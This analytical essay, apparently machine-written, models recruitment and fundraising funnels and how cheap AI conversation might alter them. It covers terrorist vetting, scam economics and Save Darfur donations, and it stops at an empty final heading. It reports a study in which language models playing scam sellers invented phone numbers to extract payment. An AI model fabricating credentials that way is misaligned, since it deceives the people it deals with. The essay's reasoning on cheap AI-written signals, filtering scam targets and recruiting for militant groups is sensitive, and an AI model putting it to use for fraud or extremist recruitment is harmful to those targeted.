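# Conversion funnels from online conversation to costly real-world action

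## The stages from first contact to costly action, and how their rates multiply

A conversion funnel is a sequence of stages from first contact with a person to a final act, with people dropping out at each stage. The term comes from marketing, where the final act is usually a purchase. Charities, political campaigns, churches, armies and criminal groups use similar funnels, since each can reach far more people than will ever do what it wants. The stage rate is the share of people at one stage who go on to the next. The overall rate is the share of everyone contacted who performs the final act.

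The funnel ends in a costly action, meaning one that requires money, time, physical effort, or social or legal risk. Clicks and stated opinions do not count. The internet long ago made it easy to send a message to a million people, but talking with them still took a lot of labour because a person had to write each answer. Parallel conversation, in which one AI system holds many separate, individually adapted conversations at the same time, removes much of that labour. It is much less clear how many extra donations, memberships or risky favours result, and the number depends on which stage had been holding people back.

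### Eight stages

| Stage | What a person has done to count |
|---|---|
| Reach | Received the message, post or advertisement |
| Reply | Answered it |
| Sustained conversation | Kept talking long enough to hear a request |
| Agreement | Said yes, or stated an intention to act |
| First small act | Done something cheap, such as signing or joining a channel |
| Vetting | Passed a check on identity, ability and loyalty |
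| Costly act | Given money, hours or effort, or taken a risk |
| Repeated act | Done it again |

Real funnels leave out some of these stages. A charity rarely vets its donors, but a group that hides people from the police has to vet everyone, because one false recruit can ruin it. Many of those who enter are sympathisers who already agree with the cause but have not acted for it, so a campaign does not need to change their opinion. Sociologists who study demonstrations use a coarser version with four steps.

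The list of stages is a way to keep count, and people do not always go through them in order. In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) asked American and Ukrainian students and a representative panel of Americans how willing they were to take part in legal activism and in illegal or violent political action. The two kinds of willingness were correlated but distinct. The results gave only mixed support to the popular "conveyor belt" view that activism leads easily to radicalism and that most radicals start as activists. The survey measured intentions, so the results show what people think they would do.

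### Ranking acts by what they cost

The actions, ranked roughly from least to most demanding, are signing a petition, giving money, attending in person, becoming a member, and giving physical help at legal risk. Signing takes a minute. Donating takes money the giver could have spent elsewhere, and attending takes hours and travel and means being seen there. Membership commits future time and often dues. Physical help, such as sheltering someone the authorities are looking for, can lead to a criminal charge.

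The ranking is rough because different actions require different resources. Rosenstone and Hansen's *Mobilization, Participation, and Democracy in America* describes campaign work as taking time, a letter to an official as taking skill with words, and a donation as taking money. A march may therefore be easier than a donation for a retired person but harder for a busy surgeon. Actions also differ in risk, which the sociologist Doug McAdam defined as the anticipated legal, social, physical or financial dangers of an activity. He distinguished risk from cost, though the two tend to rise together.

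Some real numbers come from Denmark, where a movement to help refugees grew very fast in September 2015. Gundelach and Toubøl (2019), in *High- and Low-Risk Activism*, surveyed people in the Facebook forums through which the movement organised itself. These are some of the acts that 2,283 respondents reported:

| Act | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Liking and sharing Facebook posts | 81% |
| Collecting and donating money | 53% |
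| Signing petitions | 50% |
| Acting as a contact person for refugees | 44% |
| Demonstrations and events | 30% |
| Money for refugees living underground | 7% |
| Civil disobedience or direct action | 5% |
| Illegal transport of refugees | 2% |
| Hiding refugees from the authorities | 2% |

The order is close to what the cost ranking predicts, except that donations are slightly ahead of petitions, probably because a few euros counted as a donation.

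These percentages need care because few forum members answered the survey. The forums had more than 100,000 members. People opened the questionnaire 16,092 times, and 2,289 at least partly completed it. Gundelach and Toubøl think it likely that those who answered were more active than those who did not. Thirty-six respondents, or 1.6% of the sample, had hidden refugees. If nobody else in the forums had done so, the share would be less than 0.04% of the membership. The true share could lie anywhere in that fortyfold range.

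The survey is better evidence of how the acts are related. People who did many low-risk things also tended to do more high-risk things (a rank correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match). But anger at the government, values and earlier membership of an activist network were associated with more low-risk activity, while the direct predictors of high-risk activity were mainly a feeling of responsibility for the refugees and previous activism on the same issue. A few people had taken serious risks after hardly any lower-risk acts. So a campaign that gets very good at collecting signatures will not necessarily get more people to take the high-risk actions at the bottom of the table, although a survey taken at one point in time cannot establish causes.

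### Intending and doing

Psychologists call the drop between agreement and action the intention–behaviour gap. Most of their evidence concerns behaviours such as exercise, diet and medical screening. The standard estimate comes from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006), which collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions, and looked at what those people then did. Intention rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups in standard deviations. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group but outdid only about 64% of it in behaviour.

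Later estimates fall on both sides of this one. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, compare it with a 2012 analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity, where intention changed by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, and a 2016 analysis of 25 experiments on exercise and diet, where the changes were 0.64 and 0.41. Behaviour therefore changed between a third and two thirds as much as intention. Some of that change did not come from changes in intention, since Webb and Sheeran also included 15 experiments in which intentions barely changed (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20.

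These figures compare averages, but a funnel's stage rate is the share of people who said yes who then acted. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46% of people who intended to exercise did not. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* repeats an earlier estimate by Sheeran that put the failure rate at 47%. The stage rate is therefore a little over one half.

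One half is almost certainly too high for costly action on behalf of a cause. Many people who intend to exercise next month also exercised last month. Conner and Norman report a correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour across 465 studies, and Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, report 0.41 for exercise alone. The 0.42 figure falls to 0.22 among studies that take past behaviour into account. Someone who has never joined a group or broken a law for one has no past behaviour of this kind to build on. The link between intention and behaviour also weakens as the goal gets harder, and jogging is easy compared with most of the actions at the lower end of the Danish table.

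The gap between intention and action consists mostly of people who mean to act and then don't, rather than people who act without having meant to. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) call the first group inclined abstainers and describe what stops them. Some forget. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did when their attention was divided. Others miss a brief opportunity, put the action off, skip a necessary preparation, or have second thoughts when the moment comes. A patient correspondent could help with some of these problems by sending a reminder or helping with a form, but fear of arrest is a different kind of obstacle.

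There are two more reasons why a "yes" at the end of a chat may not lead to action. First, stable intentions predict behaviour far better than unstable ones (correlations of 0.60 and 0.27 in a study that Conner and Norman describe), and intentions are often unstable. Jekauc and colleagues cite work in which about half of the variation in exercise intentions came from changes within the same person over time. Second, when an intention expresses who someone wants to be, having other people notice it can make that person less likely to act, because they already feel like that kind of person. Some of the warm declarations a campaign collects may have this effect.

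Researchers nonetheless often measure only intentions, because they are easy to measure. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, defend doing this in their own study of climate action as a foundation for later work on behaviour. This approach looks unreliable for AI persuasion, since Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

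### Multiplying the rates

The number of final acts is the number of people contacted times the product of the stage rates:

final acts = people contacted × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

Each *r* is the share of people at one stage who go on to the next. The following campaign and all its rates are invented.

| Stage | Stage rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 2% | 20,000 |
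| Finish a conversation | 50% | 10,000 |
| Agree to act | 20% | 2,000 |
| Act | 5% | 100 |

The overall rate is 0.01%, or one act for every 10,000 people contacted.

Doubling any one of the rates doubles the output. No rate can pass 100%, however, so lower rates have more room to improve. Half of those who reply already finish a conversation, so improving that stage could at most double the output. Only 5% of those who agree go on to act, which leaves room for a twentyfold increase. The effect of an improvement reported in percentage points (the difference between two percentages) depends on the starting rate. A gain of 5 points doubles the output if it takes a rate from 5% to 10%, but adds only a tenth if it takes a rate from 50% to 55%.

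Mistakes multiply as well. Someone who overestimates each of the four rates by 30% will forecast 286 acts where 100 occur.

### When a stage can only take so many

Multiplying the rates works only if each stage can handle everyone who reaches it, which is often not the case. A stage's capacity limit is the most people it can handle per week. Suppose that in the invented campaign an organiser has to meet each of the 2,000 people who agree, and that the organisers can manage 100 meetings a week. If 5% of the people they meet go on to act, the campaign produces 5 acts a week, and meeting all 2,000 takes 20 weeks. If the campaign instead contacts ten million people and the rates hold, 20,000 agree and the meetings take 200 weeks, but the campaign still produces 5 acts a week.

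Written out, the weekly output of a funnel with one such limit is

acts per week = (arrivals per week or the capacity limit, whichever is smaller) × later stage rates

Extra contacts increase output only until the limit is reached, and extra organisers increase it only after that. Past the limit, another ten million messages would not add anyone, but a second team of organisers would double the output.

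That conclusion holds if the organisers meet people in the order they arrived. A longer queue could help if they can pick out people among the 20,000 names who act at 10% instead of 5%, because the same 100 meetings a week would then produce 10 acts instead of 5. But intentions are unstable, so people at the back of a 200-week queue will have lost interest or moved house.

Thieves may steal bank passwords by the millions, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage "mules", people who move the money for them (Herley 2012, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*). The thieves again have to spend effort on each person when the fraud moves offline.

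Military recruiting is a legal example of the problem. The National Academies' *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources*, a review of research on American military recruiting, describes models in which even a walk-in applicant takes up a recruiter's time. In these models, enlisting more people with low test scores leaves less time to find people with high scores. One model, from 1985, separates supply-constrained recruiting, where enlistments fall short of the quota, from demand-constrained recruiting, where they exceed it. An analyst of any funnel needs to know which condition applies before predicting the effect of more contacts.

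### Why rates fall as a campaign grows

Even without a capacity limit, ten times the contacts will usually produce less than ten times the actions, because the most willing people respond first and later messages reach people who care less. The most willing respond first either because the campaign starts with its past supporters and their friends or because they come forward on their own.

Herley's paper gives this a precise form. Imagine a population in which a fraction *d* of people would yield something if approached. Each success brings a net gain *G* and each failure costs *C*. Approaching everyone pays only if

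*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If one person in a hundred would yield, approaching everyone is profitable only when a success is worth more than 99 times the cost of a failed approach. Otherwise, it makes sense to rank people by how promising they look, start at the top, and stop where the failures begin to cost more than the successes bring in. This may leave out most of the people who would have yielded. Herley gives an example in which the ranking places a likely victim above an unlikely one nine times in ten. If approaching everyone in the top 1% would still lose money, the fraudster does best to approach only about 5% of the people who would have paid. The same reasoning answers the question in Herley's title, "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" Each reply to a scam e-mail leads to hours of correspondence, so an absurd story saves money by putting off everyone except the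 most credulous.

Cheap conversation lowers *C*, the cost of a failed conversation. As *C* approaches zero, almost any *d* satisfies the condition, and it becomes worth talking to people whom human staff would have ignored. Their stage rates will be lower, so a campaign run by an AI system could have worse average rates than one run by volunteers and still produce more acts. This is a reason to count the acts as well as measure the rates.

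Averaging many estimates from military recruiting, the National Academies found that 10% more recruiters led to about 5.5% more enlistments by highly qualified recruits. In an early estimate for the Navy, doubling advertising raised such enlistments by only about 5%. The recruiter estimates range from less than 1% to more than 16% for the same 10% increase, and the more careful designs tend to give smaller numbers. Even if enlistments do rise by a smaller percentage than recruiters, as the average suggests, this can't show that the most willing people enlist first, because recruiters competing for the same school-leavers would produce the same pattern.

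Returns rise before they fall. A reanalysis of an old advertising experiment, which the National Academies also describe, fits an S-shaped curve: advertising has no effect below some minimum level, then each extra dollar does more than the last, then less, and finally nothing. A small campaign may be on the part of the curve where returns are still rising.

### Rates that belong to different people

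A change at the top of a funnel can alter the rates below it, because it changes who enters. Suppose that 5,000 of the 20,000 people who replied in the invented campaign are keen and account for 90 of the 100 acts, while the other 15,000 are merely curious and account for 10. A cleverer opening message then doubles the replies to 40,000, but all the newcomers are merely curious. If they act at the same rate as the first curious group, they add about 13 acts. The total rises by 13% to about 113, whereas doubling the reply rate in the formula and leaving the other rates unchanged would have predicted 200.

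Combining rates from different studies has the same flaw, but worse. Suppose an experiment finds that 20% of strangers agree to attend a meeting when a chatbot asks them, and a survey of long-standing members finds that half of those who promise to attend do so. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10% of strangers will attend. But strangers may follow through less often than members, and if only one in twenty of those who agree turns up, the correct figure is 1%. The product is valid only if the rates come from the same people followed from stage to stage, or at least from people who entered the funnel in similar ways.

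Conversion rates also change over time. *An Integrated Model of Recruiting Resources* (Calkins, Wenger and colleagues, 2025) updated a statistical model of US Army recruiting with data from 2019 to 2022. The estimated effect of cable and broadcast television advertising had fallen to nearly zero, digital advertising had become the most cost-effective way to get enlistment contracts, and the measured effectiveness of recruiters had declined for unclear reasons.

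### An earlier use of the idea

Well before chatbots, research on terrorism suggested that different audiences need different recruitment methods. Daly and Gerwehr (2006), in *Al-Qaida*, a handbook chapter from the American research institute RAND, described models that al-Qaida might be using to attract members. In the net, recruiters treat an audience as uniform and ready to join, and give everyone the same message. The funnel is for people whose identity and motives would have to change a good deal before they joined, so recruiters lead them through successive steps, and many leave along the way. In infection, a trusted member of a closed group recruits others in it one at a time. The seed crystal is for populations that recruiters can't easily enter, and relies on conditions in which people recruit themselves.

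All four are funnels in the wider sense used here, since people drop out in each. The net has few stages, while the RAND funnel has many. In the seed crystal, recruits select themselves. In infection, recruits bring in further recruits, which the formula above doesn't account for. If each person who acts brings in on average *b* others who also act, and *b* is below 1, the total is the original number divided by (1 − *b*). With *b* = 0.2, the 100 acts of the invented campaign become 125.

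The Wilson Center's *Recruiting Terrorists Online* later turned the same terms into consecutive phases of online recruitment: net, funnel and infection, followed by "activation". Both versions describe routes, but neither gives numbers for how many people leave at each stage.

### Where parallel conversation enters

In the invented campaign, 10,000 people finish a conversation. At half an hour each, that takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. That alone would limit how many conversations a small group could hold, and an AI system removes this limit. The system might also raise the reply rate by writing better first messages, keep more people talking, win more agreement by adapting to each person, or stop those who agreed from forgetting, but each of these possible effects needs its own evidence.

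Later stages may depend on things that conversation does not supply. Vetting may require meeting in person, and the act may need physical presence, a vehicle or a willingness to be arrested. Suppose an AI system doubles the share of people who agree, from 20% to 40%, and the newcomers are as serious as the rest. In the campaign without meetings, acts rise from 100 to 200. In the campaign limited to 100 meetings a week, they stay at 5 a week. The effect of parallel conversation therefore depends on which rates and limits it changes, and on whether those determine the number of acts in that kind of campaign.

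## Why recruiters and recruits need proof of trustworthiness

Vetting matters most to groups whose members could go to prison. Social scientists use signalling theory, the study of how people judge hidden qualities from observable signs, to analyse vetting in these groups.

### The recruiter's dilemma

*The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) describes recruitment to a militant group as a trust game. The recruiter gains by admitting a genuine supporter and loses, perhaps everything, by admitting a spy, but must decide without knowing which one the applicant is. Refusing everyone is safe but leaves the group without recruits.

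The recruiter wants willingness to fight, loyalty and vigilance, but can't see them directly and has to rely on outward signs that tend to go with them. A spy can learn to display these signs, so the recruiter needs hard-to-fake ones, which are easy for a trustworthy person to give and hard for an impostor. Suppose admission is worth *B* to either of them. A sign separates the two if the burden of giving it is less than *B* for the honest applicant and more than *B* for the impostor. If the burden is the same for both, the sign is useless, however great the burden. In Hegghammer's example, a battle wound from Afghanistan is better evidence than a speech in praise of Osama bin Laden, which anyone can give.

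Persuasion plays little part in this. Hegghammer remarks that a recruit who needs a lot of persuading is untrustworthy by definition. If so, an AI system that is good at winning over the undecided would supply such a group with people the group turns away. The system would be more useful for finding sympathisers who are already willing.

### The Saudi case

Hegghammer applied the idea to al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula, which operated in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. He collected 260 names from the group's publications and other sources, and looked more closely at the 69 most active and best-known fighters. At least 38 of the 69, or 55%, had previous experience of jihad abroad. To get it, they had spent savings and time away from work and family, and risked injury or arrest. Veterans could show this experience in conversation through stories, songs and knowledge that an outsider would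 struggle to copy. Recruiters also trusted veterans to vouch for others. Recruits then went through what Hegghammer calls "costly induction", such as weeks of living in a training camp.

The signs that worked varied by country. Knowledge of weapons was a useful sign in Saudi Arabia because the country had no conscription. Recruiters also saw weeping during prayer as a good sign, though it might count against a soldier elsewhere.

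The group published constantly online and its members took part in discussion forums, yet Hegghammer found no account of anyone joining online. Its leaders apologised that they could not accept offers made over the internet and told the senders to form their own cells. One man was so frustrated at finding no collaborators that he carried out an attack alone. Recruiters instead met candidates in private homes, at veterans' gatherings and at lectures by radical preachers. Attending such a gathering was already some evidence of trustworthiness, since a newcomer needed the right connections to get in and a spy there would be outnumbered.

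Hegghammer argues that online talk takes too little effort to prove anything. He rejects two alternatives, that the leaders preferred meeting face to face or that they feared being tracked, because they used the internet so heavily for everything else. That doesn't quite rule out fear of tracking, since taking on a recruit eventually requires telling a stranger where to find you, while publishing a magazine does not. But telling a stranger is dangerous mainly because the stranger may be a spy, so this explanation overlaps with Hegghammer's. A bigger weakness is that he had no first-person accounts by the recruiters and no records of the people they rejected, so veterans may have filled the core of the group partly because they were keener to join.

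### Trust on the forums

Hegghammer also studied Arabic-language jihadi forums between 2006 and 2011. In *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, he reports that distrust was high and direct recruitment rare. Text carries few of the non-verbal cues that give impostors away in person. Trust fell further as authorities policed the forums more closely, and by 2014 people used them mainly for low-stakes activities such as sharing propaganda and arguing about ideology. A little trust between individuals survived, based on reputation systems and a few signs that took time to produce. Hegghammer sees the same weakness among pro-democracy activists in authoritarian countries.

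It is less clear how much of the distrust comes from talking online and how much from being watched. At a talk Hegghammer gave at Yale, a researcher there suggested comparing the jihadi forums with other kinds of forum to find out, according to the Yale Daily News. Trust fell as policing increased, which suggests that surveillance caused much of the distrust. Groups that the police ignore may therefore find it much easier to recruit online.

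Some online recruitment did happen. Torres-Soriano (2014), in *The Hidden Face of Jihadist Internet Forum Management*, had access to the Spanish court file on Faisal Errai, who ran a forum called Ansar Al Mujahideen. The file included private messages from 2008 to 2010. Errai recruited people online and, once he believed in a candidate, put them in touch with armed groups. Torres-Soriano concludes that a record of participation in the forums was a sufficient credential for joining such groups. He does not count how many people joined this way, so such recruitment may still have been rare.

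The time Errai spent working online was good evidence of his commitment but poor evidence of what he would do under pressure. He had no combat experience or religious training, but his "five years at the computer screen" made up for both and took him to the top of the online network. He also drank alcohol and smoked hashish every day. The Saudi recruiters, who regarded even ordinary smoking as a very bad sign, would probably have sent him home, but nobody on the forum could see him. He was not an infiltrator, but soon after his arrest he began cooperating with the police and told them where he had hidden a memory card with copies of the forum's private messages.

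The forum's administrators were suspicious of almost everyone. They searched the web for applicants' e-mail addresses and pseudonyms, delayed new accounts, and withdrew one member's access to restricted sections because he asked too many questions. Torres-Soriano found that these precautions slowed admissions and intimidated existing members, so vetting lowered the forum's output even when it caught nobody.

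### If machines can put in the hours

Time spent talking on a forum is a hard-to-fake sign of trustworthiness only if an impostor has to spend it too. A police officer who poses as a militant for an hour a day cannot use that hour for another case, while a real enthusiast would have been on the forum anyway. An AI system could write messages for many impostors at once, which seems to make time-based signs easy to fake. This is an inference, and the nearest evidence comes from job applications.

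Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short remote jobs. Applicants had to spend time tailoring a cover letter to each job, and those with well-tailored letters were more likely to hear back. In April 2023 the site launched a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had used it. Employers gave more weight to the site's reputation score, which summarises past work, and the score's correlation with replies rose by 22%.

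The total number of people hired did not noticeably change, though different people may have gotten the jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about workers' ability from written applications. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

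These results support half of the inference. Writing lost much of its value as a sign within a month, but a track record gained value. The difference is that writing takes hours of work, while a track record takes calendar time. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ran 1,200 short scam conversations with ten language models, each of which played both the seller and the buyer in its own conversations, for a total of about $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. At that price, one conversation a day for five years would cost about $28, but it would still take five years. If someone creates a thousand false identities today, a recruiter who insists on old accounts can ignore them for now.

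A group that learns to distrust written signs of trustworthiness would probably rely on something else, as the employers did. Militants could ask a known member to vouch for an applicant or meet the applicant in person, both of which take up the time of people the group already trusts. Conversation that takes little effort could therefore reduce the number of applicants a group can vet, because each one would need more of that time.

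### How infiltration grows with the group

If each accepted recruit has an independent chance *q* of being an infiltrator, the chance that *n* recruits include none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, the chance that 100 recruits are all genuine is about 37%.

| Recruits accepted | Chance of no infiltrator if 1% are infiltrators | Chance if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
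| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A group that wants to grow tenfold without raising its risk must therefore let in infiltrators at about a tenth of the old rate. Rapid growth tends to raise that rate, because it leaves less time to vet each applicant.

The share *q* depends on who applies as well as on the vetting. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 100 of them infiltrators, and that vetting admits half of the genuine applicants and 5% of the infiltrators. The group takes in 450 genuine recruits and 5 infiltrators, so *q* is 1.1%. If the signs become so easy to fake that infiltrators pass as often as genuine applicants, the group takes in 450 genuine recruits and 50 infiltrators, and *q* is 10%. Accepting ten people is then about as risky as accepting a hundred was before.

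The assumption that infiltrators join independently is a simplification, because one who gets in can vouch for other infiltrators. The damage also depends on how much each member knows, so one informer won't necessarily expose everyone.

How much infiltration a group can bear depends on what is at stake. Let a genuine recruit be worth *V* and an infiltrator cost *L*. Admitting someone makes sense only if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qL*, which means

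*q* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If an infiltrator does 200 times as much harm as a recruit does good, the group should refuse anyone with more than about a 0.5% chance of being an infiltrator. By that standard, the recruits in the 1% column are too risky to accept. *L* is also likely to rise as the group grows, because an infiltrator has more to betray.

### The recruit's side

Recruits also need proof of trustworthiness, because the recruiter may be a fraud who will not pay or, worse, a police officer. Hegghammer said in the Yale talk that government agents posing as jihadists have drawn radicals into plots that ended in the radicals' arrest. Fear of this deters people who would otherwise help a group. One administrator of Errai's forum complained that he could not get help with uploading material because everyone was afraid of ending up in jail.

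The forum also had to prove itself to its users. When rival forums spread rumours about its credibility, the administrators obtained a letter of support from a well-known preacher and displayed it as a banner. In Hegghammer's forum study, people continued to trust propaganda to be authentic more than they trusted one another, partly because the videos were in formats that were hard to fake. That protection has probably weakened. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites deepfakes that convincingly impersonate people in live audio and video.

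Squire's experiment tests a simple version of the recruit's question of whether to trust a stranger who asks for something. The seller offered free garden furniture but asked for a delivery fee in advance. Three of the four types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again, paid in 21%. Some sellers invented that evidence. One model, Kimi K3, gave this buyer an invented phone number 16 times and got the money every time.

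People might well behave differently from these buyers, which were language models whose instructions mentioned a simulation and which couldn't call the phone number. A fake number is easy to type, and is hard to pass off as real only if somebody calls it. The experiment therefore shows that some models will produce false credentials on request, but not how often a person who checked the credentials would believe them.

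When both sides check each other, the stage rate for vetting is the share of people the group would accept multiplied by the share of those people who would trust the group. If these are 50% and 30%, 15% get through. An AI system that holds a million conversations gives the recruiter more candidates but may make each one more suspicious, because a message that anyone could have received is weak evidence that the sender is serious.

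### Implausible openings and cheap conversation

Fraudsters also need to vet people, but they are checking whether the target will pay. In Herley's account, the absurd "Nigerian" e-mail does this by putting doubtful people off. Of the scam e-mails in one online collection, 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named other West African countries. Herley thinks a more believable story would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but would lower the profit because the fraudster would waste so much time on people who never pay.

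The waste gets worse quickly as good targets become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failed attempt, and the fraudster can rank a likely victim above an unlikely one nine times in ten. If 10% of the population would pay, the most profitable plan takes money from 8.2% of the population, but if only 1% would pay, it takes money from just 0.34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims cuts successes 24-fold because the fraudster has to be much choosier.

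When conversation costs almost nothing, fraudsters have little reason to be choosy about whom they talk to, but a fraud usually has later stages that still cost money.

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000 before costs (all figures here are invented). Talking to each target costs $20 in labour, and preparing to receive the money costs another $10. If every target goes through both stages, the fraudster breaks even when 3% of them pay. If conversation were free, the break-even rate would fall to 1%, but it could not go lower as long as every target reached the second stage.

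Free conversation can also replace the absurd opening as a filter. If the conversation weeds out nine in ten of the people who will never pay and keeps everyone who will, the break-even point drops to about 0.1%. The fraudster can then open with a believable story, talk to everyone who answers, and screen them just before the first expensive step. Herley's model therefore implies that openings should become more plausible as conversation gets cheaper.

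Romance-baiting scams show some sign of this. A stranger builds an online relationship and then asks for money, often starting with an ordinary-looking message to a "wrong number". Trafficked workers conduct some of these conversations, and United Nations investigators, cited by Squire, put their number in the hundreds of thousands. Forced labour costs the scammers little, which may be why they can pay for the work that a believable opening takes. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of such scams, found reports of AI-written first messages but none, at that time, of AI handling the whole trust-building stage.

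The evidence for Herley's explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* (Cognition and Culture) points out that Herley has no data on which e-mails succeed. Beginners may be copying an old format and mostly failing, while a few fraudsters with better stories make the money. The cost argument could still be right about what a well-informed fraudster should do.

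People fighting fraud can also hold conversations cheaply. Herley suggested planting false targets to waste fraudsters' time, and Satyam and colleagues model what happens when AI agents pose as victims to AI scammers. A scammer who gives up on a real victim loses one payment, but one who trusts a fake victim may lose a mule account, the bank account the stolen money was to pass through, because the agent reports its details. The scammer reveals these details only at the end of the conversation. In the model, scamming becomes unprofitable once the share of fake victims passes certain thresholds. These thresholds depend on the assumed costs and abilities, but fake victims can work without wasting the scammer's time, because even a scammer whose conversations are free will run short of accounts.

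### When the task is small and paid

A group may not need to vet people if it pays strangers for small tasks and tells them nothing. The condition for accepting a recruit supports this up to a point. If a completed errand is worth $500 to the group and an informer can cost it at most a $50 fee, the group gains by hiring even when *q* is as high as 90%. Many mules fit this description, since they are often unwitting people recruited through job offers or romance scams. The Saudi leaders avoided vetting in a different way. They advised online volunteers to form their own cells, so they admitted nobody and revealed nothing.

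Both methods have drawbacks. The Saudi leaders gave up control over who acted and what they did. Paying people attracts opportunists, as the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in work that Hegghammer builds on, so groups with money tend to get more recruits but less commitment. An opportunist may take an advance and disappear, or falsely claim to have done the job, which is one reason online task marketplaces ask for proof of completion. Small tasks can also expose the group, because a person who does ten of them may learn enough to be worth vetting, and a money mule knows the account number from the start.

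Even if a recruiter stops checking recruits, the recruits still need to know whether they can trust the recruiter. Someone who is offered $200 for an errand, and would pay $10,000 to avoid being arrested for it, should refuse if they think there is more than about a 2% chance that the client is the police. The people who were hired online for sabotage and whose cases have reached court presumably thought the risk was lower, needed the money badly, or did not understand what they were being paid to do.

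## Fundraising records: how many online supporters give money

Charities have to account for every payment, so their records show fairly precisely how many people who start with a small act go on to give money. One of the most complete records of an online movement comes from Save Darfur, an American campaign against the mass killing in the Darfur region of Sudan.

### The Save Darfur Cause

The campaign had a page on Causes, an application inside Facebook that let users join a cause, invite friends and give money. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) tracks who joined, who recruited whom and who gave what over 989 days from May 2007. By the end, in January 2010, the Cause had 1,174,612 members, who had given $90,776, an average of about 8 cents each.

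Lewis and colleagues based their main rates on the 1,085,463 people who joined in the first 689 days, because more recent joiners had had little time to do anything. Of the early joiners, 72.19% never recruited anyone and 99.76% never donated. If joining counts as the first small act, the stage rate from joining to donating was 0.24%. The average gift was $29.06, and 94.72% of donors gave only once.

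Donors were more than twice as likely as other members to recruit someone, and recruiters were nearly four times as likely as non-recruiters to donate. But so few members donated that these ratios imply a donation rate of only about 0.5% even among recruiters.

The Cause was much more successful at recruiting members than at raising money. Existing members recruited 81% of the membership, so each member brought in 0.81 others on average. With *b* = 0.81, the earlier formula for recruits who bring in recruits gives a total of nearly 1.2 million members, starting from the 224,653 who joined on their own. Without the most influential 1% of members, the people they recruited, and everyone those people recruited in turn, the Cause would have had 63% fewer members and raised 47% less money.

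The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for members who joined the Cause on their own as for those recruited by a friend. Applying that ratio to the whole membership gives donation rates of roughly 0.6% for those who joined on their own and 0.16% for recruits, so the fifth of members who joined on their own supplied nearly half of the donors.

A recruit's odds of donating were about seven times as high if the recruiter had donated. The odds fell by 0.5% for each additional person the recruiter brought in. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that people who invite many friends choose them less carefully. An AI system might avoid that problem because it could tailor a million invitations, but those invitations would not come from a friend who has donated.

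It is unclear whether donors influenced their friends to give or simply had friends with money to spare. Alex Hanna raised this question in a comment on the study's page. Lewis and colleagues replied that they could not tell, because they had no information about the members' circumstances or about Facebook users who were never recruited.

### Did the members do anything else?

Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism" in this case. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studies protest and social media, objected on the study's page that they had measured only what people did on one platform. High-school students, she said, rarely donate to anything, but some may have become politically active after encountering politics through the Cause. Lewis and colleagues agreed that they had no data on offline behaviour, but argued that inviting one friend or giving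 one dollar takes so little effort that people who did neither are unlikely to have done much else.

That reply is plausible for most members, but donations are a poor test of commitment for people who have no money to give. A student without a credit card may still have time to march. "Illusion" is also a little harsh, since more than a quarter of the members recruited someone.

Two other commenters thought the platform was part of the problem. Bridgit Evans, who had worked in the Save Darfur movement, wrote that people never trusted Facebook with donations, so campaigners tried to move their followers onto e-mail lists. She also said the movement peaked in 2006, before the Cause existed, when more than 100,000 people rallied in Washington. Dave Karpf pointed out that the company behind Causes made its money by selling the names of potential supporters to charities, which could then ask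 them for donations. If a member later gave by post, the Cause's records would not include the donation. The 0.24% is therefore a minimum for the share of members who gave to the campaign.

Tufekci also argued that the effect of social media probably depends on whether people are fighting for themselves or for distant strangers, and on how much repression they face. She added that a failure in one campaign doesn't show that social media was unimportant in a successful one, and she wondered whether members could see how a donation would save Darfur. Lewis and colleagues accepted that the effect varies. But they had chosen the Cause because one of them was already studying the movement offline, and they did not know how little it had raised until the data arrived. That makes their case fairer evidence than one picked for its success, though it is only one case from the early years of Facebook.

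### Response rates in 2025

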